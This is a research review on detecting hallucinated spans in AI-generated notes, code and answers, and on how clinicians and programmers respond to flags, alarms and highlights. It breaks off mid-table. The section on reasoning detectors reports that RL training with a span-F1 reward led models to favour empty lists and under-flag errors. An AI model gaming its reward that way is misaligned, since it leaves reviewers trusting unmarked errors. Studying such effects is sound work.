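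A probe can also check text that a different model wrote. The probe's own model reads the text, and the probe scores the hidden states. Its AUROC is usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text its own model wrote. A developer whose scribe runs on a closed model could therefore attach a probe to an open model and run every draft through that model. However, the test included only open models, and the probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones.

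Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that errors can be easier to detect from the hidden states of an outside model than from those of the model that wrote the text. They trained classifiers to separate the first token of each error from the tokens that continue it. Their most precise classifier found 23% of the first tokens, with a precision of 54%, when it used the hidden states of SmolLM2, the small model that wrote the text. It found 28%, with a precision of 63%, when it used those of Gemma 2 on the same text. The experiments used only small models and a single training run for each result. The low recall suggests that a probe may often locate an error only roughly, which would matter for an interface that must colour the right words.

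### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced it with a small multilayer neural network, which can also capture interactions between activations. The paper used the same kind of labels as Obeso and colleagues but scored tokens instead of whole entities, so its figures can be compared with each other but not with theirs.

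| Test material | Linear AUROC | Nonlinear AUROC | Linear found | Nonlinear found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 0.902 | 0.953 | 69% | 70% |
| Long answers, extended set | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61% | 64% |
| Medical answers | 0.965 | 0.955 | 74% | 77% |
| Trivia | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17% | 69% |

The case for a nonlinear probe is weaker than the AUROC figures suggest. Except on trivia, it found only one to three percentage points more errors than the linear probe at a 10% false-alarm rate, and its AUROC on medical answers was lower. Its recall on the extended set was 8%, against 58% for the linear probe, at the cut-off the researchers used for their other measures. The results also show signs of a reporting problem, because the accuracy column repeats the AUROC to four decimal places in every row. Token entropy also scores 0.31 on trivia, far below chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues measured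 0.84 or more.

Probes look strongest when compared with a single simple score such as entropy, but better use of the model's visible output might achieve much of the same gain. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the output-side information available when a model answers into one strong classifier, then added hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

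### Detectors that read the source

A web search can show that a court case was invented, but only the recording can show that the dose in the doctor's note is wrong. Obeso and colleagues did not train their probe to catch contradictions with a supplied document. Giving a detector both the output and its source is the more direct approach for notes, summaries and translations.

The simplest detector is a *span tagger*. It reads the source and the output together, gives each output token a probability of being unsupported, and joins neighbouring tokens above a cut-off into spans. A generative detector instead lists the unsupported passages, which software then locates in the output. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes another design, which hides a span of the output and tries to recover it from the source. The detector flags the span if its confidence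 is low and gives the best-matching source passage as evidence, so the same calculation could supply both a highlight and a link.

Researchers usually score these detectors by *span-F1*, which counts the characters that the flagged spans share with the truly unsupported ones:

- precision = shared characters ÷ all flagged characters
- recall = shared characters ÷ all unsupported characters
- span-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

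If the only error is "10 mg" (five characters, including the space) and the detector flags "amlodipine 10 mg" (16 characters), recall is 100%, precision is 31% and span-F1 is 0.48. A doctor would find the error just as easily as with a perfect flag, so span-F1 can be too harsh. It can also hide serious misses, because one invented sentence of 100 characters counts as much as twenty wrong five-character doses.

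### A benchmark for code and documents

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a benchmark that covers code and the output of programming tools as well as ordinary documents. It combines new examples with two existing benchmarks, RAGTruth and PsiloQA. To make the new examples, the researchers started with correct answers and had a language model propose small false replacements, such as a method name that does not exist. Software then made the replacements and recorded exactly which characters were wrong. The researchers reviewed every code example in the test set.

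Their best detector was a generative model with two billion parameters, trained on material of all these kinds:

| Test material | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software README files | 0.889 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Wikipedia | 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.817 |
| Research papers | 0.752 | 0.745 | 0.749 |
| PsiloQA (questions in 14 languages) | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.732 |
| Tool output | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
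| Answers from coding assistants | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 |
| RAGTruth | 0.601 | 0.548 | 0.574 |
| All material | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.689 |

The lowest score, on RAGTruth, is the most relevant to a reviewer because that dataset contains errors that language models actually made, marked by people in summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data. The errors in the five new sources were created deliberately. The tasks also differ, so the gap in scores does not measure how much easier artificial errors are to detect, but the overall figure of 0.689 probably overstates how well the detector would perform on real errors. About half of the new examples contain an error, a much higher rate than in routine notes or code changes.

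Unsupported spans are hard to detect in code because a correct new line may have no counterpart in the existing files. A wrong condition may use only real names, so a detector can recognize the error only by comparing the condition with the programmer's request. An earlier detector trained on ordinary documents reached a span-F1 of only 0.17 on the code answers. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, reached 0.22 with a prompt written for the task. It found 59% of the unsupported text, but about seven in eight of the characters it flagged were false positives.

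### Reasoning before flagging

Checking a draft against its source takes several steps, so a detector might benefit from reasoning before it answers. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason first, using reinforcement learning with span-F1 as the reward. The model reads the source and the output, writes out its reasoning and lists the unsupported spans. If the text has no errors, an empty list earns the full reward of 1.

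This reward had a side effect. An empty list is easy to produce, while locating an error exactly is hard, so training favoured models that flagged too little. The researchers halved the influence of error-free texts, which raised the smaller model's recall from 47.3% to 51.2% and lowered its precision from 64.9% to 62.9%. These are their results on RAGTruth, averaged over its three tasks:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
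|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30% | 71% | 0.42 |
| o3, prompted | 43% | 63% | 0.51 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, trained without reasoning | 54% | 47% | 0.50 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, trained to reason | 63% | 51% | 0.56 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, trained to reason | 61% | 56% | 0.58 |

A small model trained for the task had the highest span-F1, but prompted GPT-5 found more of the unsupported text than any of the trained models. A reviewer who could tolerate many false alarms might prefer GPT-5. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, and current models may do better.

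In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested four large prompted models on more than 1,000 human-annotated examples. The best model achieved an F1 of 0.67, with errors described in free text instead of marked as spans. The researchers identify two reasons why the models struggled. The models often flagged a statement for leaving out a detail, although they were told to check only what the output contained. They also tended to accept statements that were true but absent from the source, which in a clinical note could mean accepting a textbook finding that the doctor never recorded.

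### New subject matter

A detector can score well on a benchmark by learning a shortcut instead of learning to recognise errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) identifies one in RAGTruth. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of its descriptions of structured data, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Labelling every data description wrong and every other response right gave an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of a leading detector based on the model's internal workings. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports a different shortcut in the benchmark HaluEval, which puts correct and hallucinated answers in the same prompt, so a detector can exploit differences in wording.

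Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors on material outside their training set. A linear probe that scored 0.80 on RAGTruth fell to 0.51, no better than guessing, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The other methods also scored close to chance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Obeso and colleagues, whose probes transferred successfully. One difference is that Dubanowska and colleagues classified whole responses, where a probe can simply learn to recognise the type of task. Another is that Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers across many subjects. Their medical test was also more similar to the training data than it sounds, because the same AI labeller looked for the same kinds of entity in both. Good results on new medical questions are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on discharge summaries or contracts.

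Additional training data can recover some of the accuracy a detector loses on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that read only a question and its answer, without a source document or the answering model's activations. The training answers were GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, with errors marked by four other AI models. The largest detector reached a token-level F1 of 65% on new solutions that contained errors, but only 49% and 41% on two sets of GPT-4o-mini's programming answers. Adding code to the training data raised those two scores to 74% and 70%.

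A change in the model that wrote the text was harder to correct for. On mathematics solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original detector scored 41%, and a detector whose training data included Gemini's answers scored only 42%. Replacing the model behind a product can therefore weaken a detector even if the documents stay the same.

### Choosing a signal

The choice depends on what the developer can read, how long the reviewer can wait and which errors matter most.

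| Signal | Access needed | Added delay | Source needed | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | The writer's token probabilities | Almost none | No | Words the model nearly wrote differently | Confident errors |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | Several more answers | No | Claims that vary between answers | Errors the model repeats |
| Probe in the writing model | The writer's weights | Almost none | No | Invented names, dates and citations | False links between real things, conflicts with a source |
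| Probe in another model | Text, and the other model's weights | One reading of the text | No | The same | The same, and more errors by unfamiliar writers |
| Detector that reads only the answer | Text only | One reading of the text | No | Faulty steps like those in its training | Errors in other subjects |
| Trained detector with a source | Text and source | One reading, or longer if it reasons | Yes | Statements the source does not support | Errors already in the source |
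| Prompted model with a source | Text and source | Usually the longest | Yes | A large share of unsupported text, without special training | True statements missing from the source |

For code, a developer can also train a model to predict which tokens programmers will edit. None of these signals can mark omissions, and automated judges are poor at detecting them even when given the source.

A hospital whose AI scribe runs on a closed model may not have access to token probabilities or activations, but it has the recording and the transcript. A detector that compares the draft with the transcript could flag "10 mg", and it could also flag the statement that the lungs are clear, because the transcript contains no examination. It would miss a wrong dose that the speech recogniser had put into the transcript. A legal assistant that answers from memory has no transcript to check against, so a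 probe for invented citations is more useful in that case.

When the reviewer can wait, another option is to search for evidence directly. Obeso and colleagues labelled their probe's training data this way, which cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds per answer. That is too slow to mark words as they appear, but it may be acceptable for a document that someone will spend ten minutes reviewing.

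### Tests with people

No published study appears to have shown reviewers probe scores for individual spans and measured how many errors they found. Obeso and colleagues illustrated their paper with yellow highlights that deepen as the score rises, but they did not test whether the highlights help readers.

The closest experiment is about a chatbot's behaviour. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calculated scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The 246 participants read a chatbot's instructions, predicted how it would behave, talked to it and then rated its behaviour. Some saw a chart of the scores that changed during the conversation, some saw a fixed chart and some saw no chart.

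Both charts made participants' predictions and ratings more accurate and reduced their overconfidence, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. The effects were modest, about a third of a standard deviation. People without technical training can evidently use information from a model's activations, but these participants were judging a chatbot's manner, and their task did not involve finding false statements.

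## Deciding how many spans to mark

A detector scores every span, and the interface flags those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The best cut-off depends on how rare errors are, how much harm a missed error does, and how reviewers behave when many flags are false alarms.

### How rarity lowers precision

The doctor's note has 100 claims, and three are wrong. Suppose that a detector with a low cut-off flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones. Call this the sensitive setting. With a higher cut-off, the strict setting, it flags 50% of wrong claims and 2% of correct ones. Averaged over many such notes, the results are:

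| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.50 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Correct claims flagged | 0.10 × 97 = 9.7 | 0.02 × 97 = 1.94 |
| Total flags | 12.1 | 3.44 |
| Precision | 2.4 ÷ 12.1 = 20% | 1.5 ÷ 3.44 = 44% |
| Wrong claims not flagged | 0.6 | 1.5 |

A false-alarm rate of 10% sounds low, but it applies to 97 claims, while the 80% recall applies to only three. If e is the share of claims that are wrong, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

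precision = r × e ÷ (r × e + f × (1 − e))

The same detector therefore looks very different on different material:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Precision, sensitive setting | Precision, strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 86% |
| 3% | 20% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% | 20% |

Precision falls when the AI scribe improves, unless the detector improves too. Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes confirmed about 1.1 errors per note. If those notes contained about 100 claims each, the bottom row is the most realistic.

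### Missed errors and wasted checks

Let M be the loss from a missed error and C the loss from checking a correct claim. If the doctor checks every flagged claim and no others, the average loss per note is 0.6M + 9.7C under the sensitive setting and 1.5M + 1.94C under the strict one. The two are equal when 0.9M = 7.76C, or M = 8.6C. The sensitive setting is better if a missed error is worse than about nine checks of correct claims.

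The same method shows when flags are worth having at all. Flagging nothing costs 3M, and checking every claim costs 97C.

| Cost of a missed error | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.3 wasted checks | Flag nothing |
| 1.3 to 8.6 wasted checks | Strict setting |
| 8.6 to about 145 wasted checks | Sensitive setting |
| More than about 145 wasted checks | Check every claim |

If a wasted check takes 30 seconds, the sensitive setting takes the doctor almost four more minutes per note and catches 0.9 more errors. That time is worth spending to catch a wrong dose, but probably not to catch a wrong adjective in the description of the knee.

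With a calibrated detector, a developer can apply this reasoning to each claim. If p is the probability that a claim is wrong, flagging it is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C ÷ (M + C). If missing an error is as bad as 19 wasted checks, the cut-off is 5%.

All of this assumes the doctor checks every flag. If the doctor checks all of the strict setting's flags but fewer than 63% of the sensitive setting's, the strict setting catches more errors, because 63% of 2.4 is 1.5.

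### Responding to alarms and to silence

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define *compliance* as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and *reliance* as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the one in "over-reliance". For the doctor, compliance means checking flagged claims, and reliance means leaving unflagged claims alone.

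In the simplest theory, false alarms weaken compliance and missed errors weaken reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded falsely in 32 of 80 trials. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

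The group with false alarms detected failures less accurately than the group with no alarm. The group whose alarm missed failures did not differ reliably from the unaided group, and its members caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. False alarms also weakened reliance. The gauge was always fine when that alarm was silent, yet during silent trials these students steered worse than those with the perfect alarm, evidently because they kept looking at the gauge. So false alarms damaged both responses, while misses damaged only reliance.

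The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about eight students. Unlike doctors reviewing a note, the students also learned about each missed failure, because the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had responded correctly. A doctor who checks a flag discovers a false alarm at once but may never discover an error the detector missed. False alarms could therefore make the doctor less responsive to flags, while missed errors leave the doctor trusting unmarked text too much, a problem that needs its own safeguards.

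### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have long dealt with alarm fatigue, because their electronic record systems warn doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that overrides of drug-allergy alerts at two large academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. These figures show that dismissing alerts can become routine, but they do not measure how many warnings doctors wrongly ignored, because overriding an alert is often the right decision.

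Ancker and colleagues looked for the cause in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians might have had too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless (overload), or they might have responded less to an alert the longer it had been in use (desensitisation).

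The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

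This study was observational, so the clinicians who received many reminders may have differed from the others in other ways. The earlier evidence that Ancker and colleagues cite is also mixed. A systematic review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Another study did find desensitisation, as the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

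Repetition is the easiest of these causes to remove. If a scribe writes the amlodipine dose in the medication list, the assessment and the plan, a detector may flag the same doubt three times. The interface could group the three flags and keep the doctor's answer for the next visit, as long as the dose and the evidence for it have not changed. This would shorten the list of flags without hiding new errors.

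Highlighted words may not tire people as quickly as pop-ups that interrupt prescribing, although some translators complain that highlights distract them. Bo and colleagues tested uncertainty highlights in a single session with four questions per person, which is too short for fatigue to develop. It is unclear whether anyone has followed users of span-level flags for weeks, so the idea that reviewers of AI text develop alarm fatigue is an inference from other kinds of alarms.

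### When an aid stops helping

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, report an estimate by Wickens and Dixon (2007) that an automated aid may not be worth using if it is correct less than 70% of the time. That figure is a poor guide when errors are rare. The sensitive setting classifies about 90% of the claims in the doctor's note correctly and the strict setting about 97%, but an interface that never flagged anything would also classify about 97% correctly. If the 70% referred to precision instead, both settings would fall short, even though the cost calculation shows that either can be worthwhile.

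Evidence from medical imaging suggests that an aid can do harm even when a fair share of its marks are correct, and that it has to meet separate limits on false alarms and missed targets. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists read images with computer-generated marks. The marks helped when they covered 90% of the abnormalities and averaged one false mark for every two images. With lower recall or more false marks, the radiologists performed worse than they did without the aid, mainly because they missed more of the unmarked abnormalities.

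People also settle into habits as they use an aid. Schuler and Yang asked 41 students to look for people in drone photographs while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid that was right in 80 of 100 trials. In the first 25 trials, eight students nearly always trusted the aid without looking at the photographs when it gave no alert. In the last 25 trials, the number rose to 20, although the aid was wrong in 16% of the trials in which it gave no alert.

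By the end, 31 of the 41 either accepted more than 90% of alarms without checking or accepted fewer than 10% that way. The two groups were about the same size, so the average rate described few of them. A hospital that finds its doctors checking half of all flags should therefore find out whether each doctor checks about half or whether some check all and others none.

### Why people miss rare errors

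Even without flags, people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but doctors seem unlikely to be more careful in an experiment than with what they took to be real patients.

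When targets are rare, people's decisions seem to change more than their ability to recognize a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

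Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, which probably strengthens the expectation that there never will be. A doctor who checks ten flags and finds ten correct claims gets similar feedback.

Flags also divide the note into two groups of claims with different error rates. Under the sensitive setting, 20% of flagged claims are wrong, compared with about 0.7% of unflagged claims. Under the strict setting, 44% of flagged claims and about 1.6% of unflagged claims are wrong. If the findings about images apply to text, reviewers will recognise errors more readily in flagged claims, and less readily in unflagged ones, than they would in an unmarked note.

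The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts, including having people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also produced more false alarms. The improvement is one argument for continuing to plant known errors in reviewers' work.

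### Graded alerts in AI Consult

A study of AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi provides field evidence on how to grade alerts and how people respond to them over time (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The clinician writes the notes and an AI model checks them, which reverses the usual arrangement. The model judges whole parts of a visit, such as the diagnosis or the treatment, instead of marking words.

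Whenever the clinician finishes one of these parts, the model, GPT-4o, grades it:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda set the boundaries between the grades by giving the model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, for instance, always count as red. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required the clinics to drastically change how they documented visits, so Penda made the threshold for them more lenient. It added the yellow grade because many useful suggestions did not justify a pop-up, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see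 whether an alert would appear.

The study compared 57 clinicians who saw the alerts with 49 for whom the model ran without showing them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last grade for at least one part of the visit was red. At first the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the alerts had little effect. Penda then made the system faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how their own rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw alerts and stayed at 40% in the other.

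Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first grade for any part was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Independent physicians who rated a sample of visits found 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with alerts during the main period, against a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month. Clinicians therefore responded more to the alerts over the eleven weeks, but this doesn't refute alarm fatigue, because Penda was improving the tool and pressing people to use it throughout. Some clinicians still complained of fatigue, and the 10% with the most visits left in red got worse again towards the end. Visits in the group with alerts also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0.

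Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment grade was red, 54% of those graded yellow and 34% of those graded green. Since about a third of the green visits still had errors, a green grade is weak grounds for checking less carefully. The grades for diagnostic test choices had no clear relationship with errors.

A later randomised trial tested the tool without added incentives to use it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans. The trial did not show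 fewer treatment failures, but these were too rare for it to detect a modest benefit.

People evidently do not always follow sound advice, perhaps partly because an alert can be correct and still not be worth reading. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, says that its recommendations are helpful about half the time and seldom wrong the rest of the time. Recommendations that are correct but unhelpful would raise the tool's precision just as much as the helpful ones.

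### Four ways to limit the flags

AI Consult combined fixed thresholds with grades based on harm, so it cannot show which mattered more. The case for each policy below rests mostly on the arithmetic and on experience with other alarms.

A fixed threshold flags every span that scores above the same cut-off. Suspicious notes therefore get more flags, which is useful because they deserve more attention. But the sensitive setting would still put about ten flags on a note with no errors. The developer must also recheck the threshold whenever the scribe or the detector changes, since the same score may no longer correspond to the same probability.

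A fixed number of flags per page lets the reviewer know how much work to expect. But if the number is four, a perfect page gets four false alarms, and a page with ten errors has at least six left unmarked. The number works better as a maximum, combined with a threshold that lets a clean page have no flags. When more spans pass the threshold than the maximum allows, the interface should show this, because the reviewer could otherwise mistake a very bad page for an ordinary one.

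Ranking by harm means scoring each claim by the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of missing the error. Suppose the amlodipine dose has a 30% chance of being wrong, and missing that error would be as bad as 100 wasted checks. It scores 30. The statement that the knee has hurt for three weeks has a 60% chance of being wrong, but missing that error would be only as bad as five wasted checks, so it scores 3 and ranks below the dose, whereas a ranking by probability alone would put it first.

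This policy comes closest to the cost calculation, but someone has to estimate the harm, and it can lower precision where trust matters most. An interface that flagged every allergy statement with a 2% chance of being wrong would flag about 49 correct statements for every error. Those flags might be worth checking, but they could still teach doctors to ignore allergy warnings. The interface would reduce that risk if it reserved its most intrusive display for claims that are fairly likely to be wrong and would cause harm if they were, and used a less prominent mark for the rest. A July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reports that tiered alerts are feasible, though only single-site studies have shown this.

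Letting reviewers set the threshold suits work in which the stakes vary. A translator might want many flags on a contract and few on an internal memo. But reviewers see every false alarm and few of the missed errors, so they will tend to choose fewer flags, especially when they are short of time. A hospital could let doctors adjust the flags for minor details while keeping a fixed minimum level of flagging for doses and allergies.

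## Highlighting suspect spans

The simplest way to display a flag is to colour only the suspect span. With "10 mg" in yellow, the doctor would see where to start checking. Five research teams have tested whether such highlights help people, using tasks that involved car shopping, computer code, logic questions and translations. One team found that highlights more than doubled the share of people who made the right choice, while another found that highlights based on token probabilities gave programmers no benefit. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how often the highlights fell on real errors and how people could check the highlighted text.

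### Red numbers in a search tool

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 American crowd workers to imagine buying vehicles for a delivery business. In each of three tasks, the workers used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The researchers built the tool on GPT-3, a model from 2020, because the newer GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities.

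One group saw plain answers. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given its main number token (the "47" in 47.2, for example) a probability of 50% or less. The third group saw the same red marks, with all other measurements in green.

The tool was nearly always right in the first two tasks, and the groups did about equally well. In the third task, its first answer was often wrong:

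| Display | Chose the right car in the third task |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red marks only | 53% |
| Red and green marks | 58% |

The improvement came mostly from people asking the tool again. Among those who began by asking for the whole comparison, 2 of 19 people in the plain-text group asked a useful follow-up question in the third task, where the tool's answer was wrong. The same number had done so in the second task. In the two groups with highlights, 5 of 24 did so in the second task and 15 of 31 in the third. The highlights therefore prompted extra checks mainly when the answer was wrong, although about half of the 31 still didn't check.

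Participants chose between two cars, so guessing would have been right half the time. The plain-text group did worse than chance because the wrong answer misled them, and the highlights raised accuracy to slightly above chance. In a companion experiment with a similar final task, people using an ordinary search engine chose correctly 93% of the time.

The set-up also made the highlights unusually reliable. Before every query except the first one in the third task, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements without telling the participants. The model could copy these numbers, and it assigned them high probability. For that one query, it had to recall the numbers from memory, and it often produced wrong ones, to which it assigned low probability. Red marks and wrong numbers therefore tended to appear together. In ordinary use, the model would have to recall every number, so some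 correct numbers would probably be marked red and some wrong ones would not.

Checking was also unusually easy, because anyone who asked again got an answer based on the correct measurements. A real system might repeat its mistake. In the companion experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for the space with them down. The experiment is good evidence that people act on accurate highlights when they can check an answer by asking one more question, but weak evidence that token probabilities can produce accurate highlights.

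### The same code with different highlights

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two sources of highlights on the same text. Thirty programmers at a large American technology company each corrected three short Python programs, with up to ten minutes per program. OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, had produced the flawed drafts in June 2022.

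Each programmer corrected one draft without highlights, one with highlights on its least probable tokens, and one with highlights based on other programmers' edits. To make the edit highlights, the researchers first asked nine other people to correct the drafts, six to a draft, and then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They call this an *edit model* because it estimates the chance that a programmer will need to edit a token.

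The probability highlights used a cut-off of 0.694, chosen so that the two methods coloured almost the same amount of text across the three drafts (205 characters for probability and 203 for edits). Any difference in the results should therefore reflect where the highlights fell, not how much text they covered.

| | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
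| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. They were also faster with edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since most people without edit highlights were still working when time ran out.

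The probability highlights often fell on correct code. Many marked the name of a new variable or words such as "class", "if" and "return", which begin a new step in a program. At such points a model has many reasonable ways to continue. In one draft, Codex used "end" as a keyword, though Python has no such keyword, and the probability highlights did not mark it.

Programmers changed only some of the highlighted code. Without highlights, they changed about 47% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, and with highlights they changed 65%. For tokens marked by probability, the figures were 23% and 26%. Programmers apparently looked at the highlighted code and left it alone when they saw nothing wrong.

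### Why the edit model was close to an answer key

The edit model in this experiment only had to count the corrections that people had already made to the same three drafts, whereas one in a real product would have to predict which parts of new code need changing. For a program that converts numbers to base 7, it highlighted a single "0" that Codex had wrongly added to every result, and deleting that character was enough to pass all the tests. For a program that finds the most common word in a text, it highlighted exactly the two items that needed fixing.

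Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a best case. They suggest that companies with AI coding assistants could train a general edit model on the changes users make to the generated code. Many of those changes would be matters of taste, such as renaming a variable, so the model would highlight some correct code. The changes would also leave out errors that users tend to overlook, so the model would fail to highlight the errors people most need help with.

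The results for the base 7 program hint at this problem. Deleting the "0" left one special case that the program mishandled and the tests did not cover. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted code with this mistake, as did three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with edit highlights took an average of 6.8 minutes to submit it, compared with 9.1 minutes for those with probability highlights and 7.5 for those with none. They may have stopped looking for errors after fixing the highlighted one, though the groups are far too small to tell. In interviews, several programmers said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

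Some people were unsure what to do even when a highlight was accurate. One programmer could not tell whether to delete the coloured word, add something to it or rewrite the whole line. In this study, people with less than a year of Python experience passed 8% of the tests, averaged over all the displays, while people with more than five years passed 52%.

### Logic questions and a plain reminder

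Bo and colleagues compared highlights with a much simpler intervention, a sentence reminding people to verify the advice. Their 400 participants each answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. The advice came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the researchers made good and bad advice equally common for the logic questions.

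In the highlight group, tokens with a log probability below −1 (a probability of about 37%) appeared in red, and other tokens below −0.5 (about 61%) appeared in pink. The researchers extended the colour to whole words and removed it from articles such as "the".

The results for the logic questions were as follows, with the reliance measures defined earlier:

| | Plain advice | Highlights | Reminder |
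|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted (RLR) | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Bad advice rejected (RSR) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Ratio of good to bad advice accepted (ARR) | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.62 |

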